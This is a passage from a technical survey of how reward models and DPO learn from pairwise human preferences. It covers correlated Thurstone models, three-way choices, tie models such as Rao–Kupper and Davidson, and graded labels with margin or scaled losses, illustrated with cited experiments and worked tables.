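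The repeated choices are more convincing. Clithero also asked the same people, ten times for each snack, whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. For fruit snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 answered each question the same way all ten times. Some of them had settled and opposite tastes, with nine always putting fruit snacks above the bar and the bar above M&M's, and six always doing the reverse.

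Because of Si's work, pooled votes that violate simple scalability no longer support the similarity hypothesis. The work doesn't affect the evidence from the phone-plan experiment, in which the cheaper plan was the right answer for everybody. Nor does it show that similarity has no effect, since people can have different tastes and also find some comparisons hard. But judgments of chatbot responses are more like the snack choices than the phone-plan choices, because they often have no agreed right answer. A developer who sees odd vote shares should therefore suspect mixed tastes at least as readily as hard comparisons.

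### Choosing the best of three

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies Thurstone's law with a separate correlation for every pair. It proves that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give exactly the same pairwise vote shares. With the zero point and unit fixed, three options have four unknowns but only three vote shares, and each further option increases the shortfall by one.

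In the simplest case, all the options have the same average utility. Every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are, so the votes contain no information about the correlations.

Asking judges to pick the best of three responses does provide that information. Suppose the three are a response A, a near-copy of A, and an unrelated response B, all with the same average utility and the same dispersion. If the judges' impressions of the three are independent, B wins a third of the time. If the impressions of A and its copy have a correlation of 0.9, B wins 45% of the time, and its share approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1. This happens because the near-copies do well or badly together and split the votes between them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such three-way choices determine all the averages and correlations, except for the zero point and unit, which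 are arbitrary.

A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), similarly reports that when annotators are of different types, pairwise judgments don't identify the mix of preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, if half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if all six possible rankings are equally common, but then B is the favourite of a third of the annotators, while in the first population it is nobody's favourite.

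Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave each model a user's ranking of four items and had it predict the user's choice between two others. In one set of simulations, all items had the same average utility, so only the correlations between utilities could help predict the choice. The standard logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets of options, got 50% right, as did a correlated model trained on pairs. The correlated model got 79% right when trained on three-way choices instead. When the true utilities were uncorrelated, the model trained on pairs estimated correlations that did not exist.

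On real data the benefit was much smaller. In a Japanese survey where everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi, three-way training reached 68%, against 65% for pairwise training and 66% for logit. On jokes and films it beat pairwise training by one to five points but was roughly level with logit, since general popularity already predicted most of what could be predicted. The correlations were still sensible, at 0.56 for *Spider-Man* and its sequel and −0.41 for *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit model's selection was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, while the three-way model's was sea urchin and tuna, which gives people who don't care for tuna an option.

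Three-way choices still don't show where a correlation comes from. B would get the same 45% if each judge's momentary impressions of A and its copy rose and fell together, or if judges had fixed tastes and those who liked A also liked the copy. Telling these explanations apart again requires repeated answers from the same judge. In language-model data, each response is usually new and appears in very few comparisons, so a developer would have to predict the correlations from the texts. In some of their film experiments, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues described each film by a text embedding, and accuracy was generally no better than when the model was given only each film's identity.

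### What a fitted Bradley–Terry model recovers

Many developers fit Bradley–Terry anyway, and the procedure returns scores whether or not the model is true. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what those scores are.

They first identify a case where the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, in which the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are drawn independently from two different sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of appearing as a winner and its probability of appearing as a loser. A response that is three times as common among winners as among losers has a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

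Some real datasets, such as those for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, come close to this condition by design because they pair a large model's responses with a small model's. If the two models write independently, Bradley–Terry fits perfectly even though no one has compared the responses. The score then measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given text. So a good fit is no evidence that the score gaps measure the strength of anyone's preference.

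When Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, training finds the closest version of it. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus an average of the mismatch between the real and predicted vote shares, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two shares are equal. If Bradley–Terry holds, the mismatch can fall to zero for every pair, so the weights don't matter given enough data. Otherwise, the scores are a compromise that favours the most common comparisons.

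The rectangles show how much this can matter. The table sets the earlier Bradley–Terry fit, with equal numbers of the three comparisons, beside a fit in which the comparison between similar shapes is ten times as common as each of the others:

| Comparison | Actual votes | Equal numbers | Ten times as many similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest over similar shape | 85% | 78% | 84% |
| Largest over different shape | 67% | 74% | 77% |
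| Different shape over similar shape | 50% | 57% | 60% |

People perceive the rectangles the same way in the last two columns. The extra data improve the prediction for similar shapes but worsen the other two. Similarly, filling a preference dataset with near-duplicate pairs could distort the scores of responses that have no near-duplicate.

The comparisons also have to link the responses to each other. If annotators compare each response only with its own close variants, the data determine how the reward model should order responses within each cluster, but not across clusters. Pukdee and colleagues give a formal measure of this connectivity, and their bound on the error in the score gaps grows as connectivity falls. In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

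### Thurstone models for AI systems

Researchers have also fitted Thurstone's law to AI systems, with and without correlations. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses almost 1.4 million comparisons of 129 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. One version of its model divides the gap between two chatbots' scores by the standard deviation of the difference in their performance, as Thurstone did, and derives that standard deviation from a few shared factors. Chatbots with similar factors have correlated performance, so a given gap in score produces a more lopsided vote.

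With ties left out, adding three factors raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645 and halved the typical error in the predicted number of wins on the training data, from 35.1 to 17.3. On held-out votes, the error rose slightly, from 30.0 to 30.4, so the extra parameters had apparently fitted noise. The rankings also hardly changed, with rank correlations from 0.96 to 1 across all 30 models in the study, including those that handle ties.

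Ameli and colleagues describe the variances of the score differences as unique and interpretable, unlike the covariances from which they derive them. But the votes depend only on the ratio of gap to standard deviation, and by the argument of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, many combinations of gaps and variances give the same ratios. The variances can therefore be unique only because of the restriction to a few factors. Ameli and colleagues also use the ratio as a distance for grouping chatbots, and observe that the groups closely follow the ranking. This is expected, because two chatbots with equal scores have a ratio of zero however different their answers are.

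In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a simpler version to study language models' own preferences. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and recorded which outcome each model picked. Their formula is Thurstone's with every correlation set to zero, so the noise variance in a comparison is the sum of the two outcomes' variances.

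Unlike Case V, this model allows some outcomes to be more uncertain than others, but it has no term for the similarity of two particular outcomes. A large variance can only partly make up for that. Suppose the options are a parrot, the same parrot with a cage, $500 and $510. A chooser might almost always take the cage and almost always take the extra $10, yet hesitate between either parrot and either sum of money. The model can fit the easy choices only if the combined variance is small for the two parrots and for the two sums. It can fit the hesitation only if the combined variance is large for each pairing of a parrot with a sum. But the four variances have the same total however they are paired, so the model can't fit both.

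Mazeika and colleagues treat a good fit as a sign that a model's preferences are coherent, and they find that larger models fit better. A chooser with perfectly steady utilities could still fit badly if the list contained many similar outcomes. It is unclear how much this affects their results, because that depends on how many of the 500 outcomes are similar.

Researchers can put the same question to a language model many times without mixing the tastes of different people, but the answer format can still make different behaviors look the same. Mazeika and colleagues allow only the answers "A" and "B", and they pool answers from both orders of presentation. A model that always answers "A" therefore ends up with a share of 50%, just like one that chooses at random. Human annotators must also pick one of two outputs, even when they see no difference between near-duplicates, and the dataset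 records the pick as a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, judgments that a forced choice has reduced to two categories, or both.

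## How ties are modelled and what they mean

Developers could avoid some forced choices by letting annotators declare a tie. Chatbot Arena users, who had this option, declared a draw in roughly 30–40% of the comparisons in three collections of votes, according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Bradley–Terry gives a tie zero probability, however close the two responses are, so training on ties requires a different model.

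### Two models of a tie

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold to Bradley–Terry. Their reason, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, was that some judges can't perceive small differences. Suppose a judge's impression of how much better a is than b equals the utility gap, g, plus noise from a logistic distribution. A judge who picks a whenever the impression is above zero follows Bradley–Terry. With a threshold α, the judge picks a only if the impression is above α, picks b only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie:

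P(a wins) = σ(g − α)

P(b wins) = σ(−g − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(g − α) − σ(−g − α)

When the gap is zero, each response wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(α)). This probability is one third when exp(α) = 2, which means α is about 0.69.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a rule about odds. Luce's choice axiom, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, implies that every option has a strength and that people choose options in proportion to their strengths. If a response's strength is exp(r), where r is its score, the odds of a win for a against a win for b must be exp(g). Davidson kept this rule and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. In the notation of Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, a number δ sets how common ties are. The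 three outcomes then have probabilities in the ratio

a wins : b wins : tie = exp(g/2) : exp(−g/2) : δ

At a gap of zero the ratio is 1 : 1 : δ, so δ = 1 gives each outcome one third. With both models set up this way, they predict:

| Utility gap | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% |
| 1 | 57.6% / 26.9% / 15.5% | 50.6% / 30.7% / 18.6% |
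| 2 | 78.7% / 15.0% / 6.3% | 66.5% / 24.5% / 9.0% |
| 4 | 96.5% / 2.6% / 0.9% | 86.7% / 11.7% / 1.6% |

Only Davidson's model satisfies the choice axiom. At a gap of 1, its odds of a win against a loss are exp(1), or about 2.72, while Rao and Kupper's are 3.71. Their odds are higher because their threshold counts close calls, where the worse response has its best chance of winning, as ties.

For training, the difference between the two models at large gaps probably matters more than the axiom. At a gap of 4, the probability of a tie is 12% under Davidson's model and 3% under Rao and Kupper's, so a tie is much stronger evidence of a small gap under Rao and Kupper's.

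### Training on tie labels

A tie label enters the loss in the same way as a preference: the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) do this for reward models in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, using Rao and Kupper's probabilities. Let s be the reward model's score gap, r(x, a) − r(x, b). The two kinds of label contribute

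a preferred: −log σ(s − α)

tie: −log σ(s − α) − log σ(−s − α) − log(exp(2α) − 1)

The last term of the tie loss is a constant. With α at 0.69, the loss is 1.10 when the scores are equal, 1.31 when they differ by 1 and 3.64 when they differ by 4, whichever response scores higher. Training on a tie label therefore pulls the two scores together, whereas training on a preference label pushes them apart.

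Chen and colleagues put both tie models into DPO. The formulas stay the same, except that s becomes the gap implied by the language model's own probabilities, as in ordinary DPO.

How strongly a tie label pulls the implied gap toward zero depends on the tie model. At an implied gap of 1, the slope of the tie loss is 0.42 under Rao–Kupper and 0.16 under Davidson. At a gap of zero, the slope is zero under both. DPO normally starts from the reference model, where every implied gap is zero, so a tie label has no effect until training on other pairs has created a gap between the two responses.

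### The experiments of 2024

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarisation. For translation into English, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French. The summaries had no such scores, so the researchers trained a DPO model on all the data and then, for each prompt, relabelled the pair with the smallest implied gap as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the total.

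Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, made the results worse on all three tasks. Versions of DPO that labelled these pairs as ties did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

Chen and colleagues also measured the implied gaps on held-out Chinese sentences. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. Most of these gaps implied a near-certain preference for one output or the other, although the outputs' quality scores were almost equal. For the Rao–Kupper version, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. When the gaps were used to sort pairs into clear and tied, the Rao–Kupper version correctly identified more of the ties (72%, against 33% for ordinary DPO) but fewer of the clear pairs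 (75%, against 87%).

Liu and colleagues used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to label ties in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of more than 160,000 human preferences. Llama labelled 847 ties and Qwen 3,553. Both are much smaller proportions than the share of draws in the Arena, and the fourfold difference suggests that the two models applied different standards for "equally good". Liu and colleagues then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on subsets with varying proportions of ties. The more ties a subset contained, the more often the tie-aware version of DPO beat ordinary DPO, as judged by the model that had not labelled the ties.

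In the most extreme comparison, every pair was labelled a tie. If training starts from the reference model, tie labels alone leave it unchanged, so a win here means only that the reference model did better than one trained on the original preferences between nearly equal outputs. That is a reason to distrust those preferences, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the tie labels.

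These are early results with small models, and neither team had human-annotated ties. Tie models have since appeared in work on ranking language models, where they are easier to use because each model takes part in many comparisons. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes Davidson and Rao–Kupper among its ranking methods. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes Davidson's model as more natural than the common shortcut of counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

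### Dropping ties or forcing a choice

Without a tie label, a developer can discard tied judgments or make annotators choose. Either can distort the gap that Bradley–Terry learns. The table shows the result for a true gap of 1, with the tie models set as before and enough judgments to remove sampling error:

| How people really judge | Gap learned if ties are dropped | Gap learned if a coin flip settles ties |
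|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Davidson | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Breaking ties by coin flip gives the worse response extra wins, so the estimated gap between the two responses shrinks. Liu and colleagues prove this for the Rao–Kupper model and show that the error in the gap can't exceed log( (1 + θ²) / 2θ ), where θ = exp(α). The limit is 0.22 when equal responses tie a third of the time (θ = 2) and 0.96 when they tie two thirds of the time (θ = 5). Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss has the same effect. It distorts the gaps but usually does little harm to the ranking. Firth and colleagues note that when every item meets every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them exactly by wins plus half their ties.

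Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the shrinkage in data without tie labels. Their correction with θ = 5 raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained with it won 56% or 54% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO, depending on the judge. They picked θ = 5 because it did best on the test set, which biases the 60% figure upward.

The 1.00 in the table means that dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model if the same two responses receive many judgments, because the remaining wins and losses still have the right odds. But preference datasets usually have only one or a few judgments per pair, so dropping a tie often removes the whole pair, and nothing then keeps their scores close together. The standard deviation of 13.2 in the translation experiment illustrates this effect. Discarding ties is nevertheless common. Chen and colleagues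 quote the developers of Llama 3, who trained with DPO on pairs in which one response was clearly better and discarded pairs with similar responses.

Another problem with forced choices is that people don't break ties at random. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (1974), Paul Slovic had people make two options equally attractive and later choose between them. For example, some students saw a gift of $20 in cash with a coupon book worth $18, and a gift of $10 in cash with a second coupon book. They stated what the second book would have to be worth to make the gifts equally attractive. Across ten such pairs, students chose the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important, such as cash, 78% of the time. A week later, they made the same choice 80% of the time.

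Because the students might have set the missing number badly, Slovic told 11 office staff to assume that one typist's advantage in quality exactly offset another's advantage in speed. Ten chose the typist with better quality. In follow-up interviews with six more people, one refused to choose and suggested a coin flip, and the other five chose quality. One of the five kept inventing advantages for that typist, such as more imagination, even after the interviewer repeated that the two were equal. Slovic's explanation is that people choose in a way they can easily justify.

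If annotators agree on which dimension matters more, 78% of them might choose the same one of two equally good outputs, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 1.27. Asking the same annotators again wouldn't expose the error, since most would repeat their choice. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to put too much weight on the quality that is easiest to defend, perhaps favouring accuracy over readability, even where the annotators think the two balance out.

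### No visible difference, equal value and inability to compare

Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's both calculate the chance of a tie from the utility gap alone. They therefore give the same chance, one third in the examples above, to two equally good wordings of "Paris is the capital of France" and to two equally good but different poems. Most people would surely call the two sentences a tie more than a third of the time, and might well prefer one of the poems.

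An annotator may also declare a tie for quite different reasons:

- **No visible difference.** The annotator doesn't notice what distinguishes the responses. This is most likely with near-duplicates, including pairs where the unnoticed difference is a wrong sign.
- **Equal value.** The annotator sees the difference and judges that it makes neither response better. The responses can be close, like the two sentences about Paris, or far apart, like the poems.
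- **Inability to compare.** Each response is better in some way, and the annotator has no settled view of how much one advantage is worth in terms of the other. This requires responses that differ in at least two ways that matter.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) distinguishes a "limit of discernibility" between options with close utilities from the case of several conflicting utilities. For texts, the first category needs to be split further, because a reader can miss a difference that matters a great deal.

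Follow-up questions can distinguish the three kinds of tie. If the annotator missed a difference that matters, highlighting the changed words should settle the tie. A small improvement to one response should break a tie between equals. It won't break a tie between responses the annotator can't compare, just as the bell on the bicycle didn't help the child choose between the bicycle and the pony.

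A tie label pulls the scores of two responses together, whatever the reason for the tie. This is right when the responses are equally good. But if one is a correct solution and the other is a copy with a wrong sign that the annotator missed, the label trains the reward model to ignore the error. When the annotator can't compare the responses, equal scores are a compromise that may not suit any actual use. For example, a short answer and a thorough one aren't equally good for someone in a hurry.

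A tie label doesn't show whether two items are alike or involve a trade-off, but a judge's written reasons could. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) presents a method for modelling such reasons, though it was developed to discover what distinguishes items such as cover letters, not to explain ties. A language model judge compares two items, names the features on which they differ and says which item is stronger on each. A statistical model then treats the chance that the judge mentions a feature separately from the chance that either item wins on it. The items look alike if the judge mentions no features, and involve a trade-off if it mentions several that favour different items.

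### Draws between chatbots

Rating systems for chatbots treat a draw as a sign that two chatbots are about equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested this on about 160,000 Arena votes on text chat, web search and questions about images. They went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. In a second run, they skipped the update after draws but still counted draws when measuring accuracy.

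Skipping draws improved prediction accuracy by a relative 3.0% for the Elo system from chess, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the search data, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains didn't come from having fewer updates. They are small, but surprising given that a third of the results were discarded.

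To find out what draws indicate, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. Intermediate ratings made no significant difference. How close the two chatbots' own ratings were hardly mattered, except that the most unequal tenth of pairings ended in draws at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

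The study measures how close two chatbots' overall ratings are, not how close two responses are, so it doesn't refute the tie models. A strong chatbot and a weak one can both name the capital of France correctly, and the utility gap between those answers is zero. The study does undermine the inference that two chatbots are equally strong because their answers tied. Tang and colleagues suggest that objective questions produce more draws because both chatbots arrive at the same answer. Many drawn responses would then have nearly the same content, but the study didn't measure how similar they were.

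### Whether reward models score equal answers alike

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, directly tests how they score equally good answers. Its Ties portion has 102 handmade prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that each have several correct answers. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

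The score combines these two requirements. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "blue" 2.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The order is right, and both correct answers lead "brown" by at least 1.5 while differing from each other by only 0.5. If "red" instead scored 6, "blue" 2 and "brown" 1, the order would still be right, but "red" would lead "blue" by 4 and "blue" would lead "brown" by only 1. Training on those scores would push a language model more strongly towards always answering "red" than towards avoiding a wrong answer.

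The leading models that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025 scored from about 67 to 91 out of 100 on this portion. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-V2 built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 81. Training data sometimes made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62 when trained on one preference dataset, 56 when trained on another and 88 when trained on both.

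The correct answers here differ in meaning, and "red" is probably no closer to "blue" than "brown" is, so a reward model couldn't pass by giving similar texts similar scores. This portion of the benchmark doesn't cover unnoticed differences or responses that are hard to compare. Its results also correlated less with performance on other tasks than those of most other portions did. Malik and colleagues say this is because those tasks don't require the same skill. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves this portion out because its own evaluation doesn't accommodate several correct answers.

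### A threshold that depends on distance

In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), Mark Glickman examined 19,453 games between chess masters and found that draws become more common as the players' average rating rises, even when the difference between their ratings stays the same. He therefore lets Davidson's δ vary with average strength. A developer could instead let it vary with the distance between two responses, which would make ties more or less common without changing the odds of a win against a loss.

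That may be too small a change, because similarity can also make the remaining votes more decisive. Suppose judges follow Thurstone's law but declare a tie when their impressions of the two responses differ by less than 0.61, a threshold that makes unrelated responses of equal value tie a third of the time:

| Utility gap | Responses | Win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated (correlation 0) | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% |
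| 0 | Similar (correlation 0.9) | 8.7% / 82.7% / 8.7% |
| 0.5 | Unrelated (correlation 0) | 46.9% / 31.4% / 21.6% |
| 0.5 | Similar (correlation 0.9) | 40.4% / 59.0% / 0.7% |

With a gap of 0.5, the similar pair ties almost twice as often as the unrelated pair, but when judges do pick a winner, they pick the better response 98% of the time for the similar pair and 68% for the unrelated pair. The judges' threshold is the same in every row, and only the noise differs. Rao and Kupper's formula has the same noise for every pair, so reproducing this behaviour would require dividing both the gap and the threshold by the distance.

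Ties also help distinguish a small gap from a hard comparison, which votes alone can't do. If the threshold is the same for every pair, the shares of wins and losses together determine the gap as a multiple of that threshold. In the last two rows, the gap is 0.82 times the threshold, although the votes are very different. Estimating the gap this way requires many judgments of each pair from people with the same tastes, which ordinary preference datasets don't have.

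A distance-dependent threshold would be justified if annotators who were free to declare a tie did so at different rates for close and distant pairs with the same utility gap. Testing this requires establishing the gap independently, for instance with questions that have known answers. Ties could also be more common at both ends of the distance range, since annotators should miss more differences between near-duplicates and find very different responses harder to compare. A threshold that only rises or only falls with distance would then be wrong at one end, so it should have to predict ties in new data better than a fixed threshold does.

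Raising the threshold α for near-duplicates weakens tie labels and strengthens preference labels, which may seem backwards. If α goes from 0.69 to 2, the pull of a tie label at a score gap of 1 falls from 0.42 to 0.22, because the model now gives ties a higher probability. The push of a preference label rises from 0.42 to 0.73, because an annotator who picks a winner despite a high threshold has probably seen a substantial difference. This inference depends on the annotator having been able to choose a tie. When the interface forces a choice, a pick between near-duplicates may be only a guess, and the higher threshold would make the reward model learn more from it.

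## Asking how much better: graded labels and training margins

The direct way to tell a guess from a strong preference is to ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. Their answers may be imprecise, but they are about the difference in quality, which a distance between the two responses doesn't measure.

The meaning of a grade depends on the annotators' instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes the predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset with the six-step scale. Annotators had to answer "slightly better" when the responses were equally correct and the difference was minor or a matter of taste, and "much better" when only one response was correct. The two solutions of 3x + 12 = 3 that differ by a minus sign would therefore get the top grade, while two very different poems might get the lowest. Annotators who saw a tie had to prefer the shorter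 response, so "slightly better" also covers some pairs with no utility gap.

### A margin or a multiplier

Let s again be the reward model's score gap between the preferred and the rejected response, so that the ordinary loss is −log σ(s). Let m be the grade, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The grade can go inside the logistic function or outside it:

margin loss: −log σ(s − m)

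scaled loss: −m log σ(s)

Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2 in 2023. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026). The scaled loss comes from HelpSteer2-Preference.

The table shows both losses for one pair. Each cell gives the loss and then its slope, which determines how strongly training widens the gap. When m = 1, the scaled loss equals the ordinary loss.

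| Score gap now | Margin, "slightly" | Margin, "much" | Scaled, "slightly" | Scaled, "much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 2.13 / 0.88 | 4.02 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.73 | 3.94 / 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 2.13 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.94 / 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.14 |

The push from the margin loss can't exceed 1, so the grade has little effect while the model has the pair in the wrong order. It has more effect once the order is right. At a score gap of 3, the push is near zero for a "slightly better" label but still half its maximum for a "much better" one. The scaled loss instead triples the push at every gap.

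The two losses also lead to different scores. Suppose many people judge the same pair, 80% prefer the first response, and everyone gives the same grade. The ordinary loss is lowest at a score gap of log 4, or 1.39. The scaled loss is lowest at the same gap, because multiplying a whole curve by 3 doesn't move its lowest point. The multiplier instead changes how much the pair counts relative to other pairs. The margin loss is lowest at 2.15 if everyone says "slightly" and at 4.10 if everyone says "much", so a margin changes the estimate of the utility gap.

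A multiplier changes the result when the two sides give different grades. If 60 people find the first response slightly better and 40 find the second much better, the weighted totals are 60 and 120, and the second response is ahead by 0.69. That is reasonable if everyone means the same thing by "much", but otherwise it is unfair to people who choose milder words.

### The losses on matched data

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models with each loss on the same 6,766 pairs, starting from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. They tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with known better responses. The scores are percentages:

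| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The starting model in the last column had learned to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings for individual responses, on a scale from 0 to 4. It already scored 93.0, and only the scaled loss improved on that.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the scaled loss might work better. First, the margin loss heavily penalises a model that ranks a pair correctly but by a small gap. For example, a "much better" pair with a gap of 1 has a loss of 2.13. Second, annotators make more mistakes about slight preferences, which count for less under the scaled loss. A third possibility is that the multiplier changes the mix of data, since tripling a pair's loss is like including the pair three times. When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't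 fit, the scores depend most on the most common comparisons, and the multiplier in effect makes pairs with large differences in quality more common.

The advantage is small, though. For each loss, the team searched over learning rates and reported the saved model that scored best on RewardBench itself. The scaled model trained from scratch also scored lower than the ordinary one on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

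Afsharrad and colleagues later compared the same two uses of the grade with three smaller base models, two NVIDIA datasets and two benchmarks. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in seven of the 12 combinations, five of them on RewardBench. With HelpSteer2 as the training data, the margin loss scored 4.5 points higher than the scaled loss on RewardBench with Llama, but 5.1 points lower with Mistral. Because the results vary this much, it is hard to treat the 1.2-point difference in the original comparison as a general result.

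### Grades as percentages

Neither loss ever pushes a gap back down, even after the model has come to treat a "slightly better" pair as hugely unequal. A fractional target does:

L = −z log σ(s) − (1 − z) log σ(−s)

where z lies between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest at s = log( z / (1 − z) ). Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest z = 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, so a slight preference aims for a gap of 1.10. If the gap has reached 3, the label pulls it back with a force of 0.20. The same formula works for DPO, with the implied gap in place of s.

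The method assumes that, for any pair, the labels average out to the share of the population that prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues compare this to the statistician Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. If the assumption holds, finer grades reduce noise. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response, a binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators may also answer 0.5, they could answer 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06.

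Liu and colleagues tested this with labels simulated from a large reward model's scores. A one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.7% on RewardBench with two possible labels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. Most of the gain came from allowing ties. The simulated labels met the assumption by construction, but human grades may not.

To help human grades meet it, Liu and colleagues would tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. The grade would then measure expected vote share instead of the utility gap. An annotator who expects everyone to prefer a response, but only slightly, would have to avoid "slightly better", and one who expects three quarters of people to prefer it strongly would have to choose that grade.

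### Grades as bands

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid assigning numbers to grades at all. Their model adds further thresholds to Rao and Kupper's threshold for ties, so that an impression between the first and the second produces "slightly better", and one above the highest produces the strongest grade. The probability of "slightly better" is

σ(s − α₁) − σ(s − α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the first two thresholds. Training learns the thresholds along with the scores, and a penalty stops both from growing without limit. If the thresholds were 0.5 and 1.5, a "slightly better" label would pull the score gap towards 1, from either side.

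This version had the best average score in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Afsharrad and colleagues also checked whether the score gaps matched the grades. On 448 held-out pairs and a seven-step scale, their model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. A model trained with the margin loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16% and 49%. In another test, shifting the training labels by one step hardly affected benchmark accuracy, which is reassuring because annotators may use "slightly" inconsistently.

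Still, the noise and the thresholds are the same for every pair. Two responses with a gap of 1 have the same chance of a "much better" label whether they are near-duplicates or completely different.

### Margins from similarity

Some developers set margins without asking annotators for grades, and they disagree about what similarity implies. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses estimated preference strength to set larger margins for pairs with "distinct responses" and smaller ones for pairs with "similar responses". That wording equates a large difference between responses with a strong preference for one of them.

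Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, aim for the opposite. They want larger margins for similar responses, on the ground that reward models find these hard to separate. They start from a cost for matching a preferred response with a rejected one:

cost = γ × (cosine similarity) + (1 − γ) × ( 1 − σ(s) )

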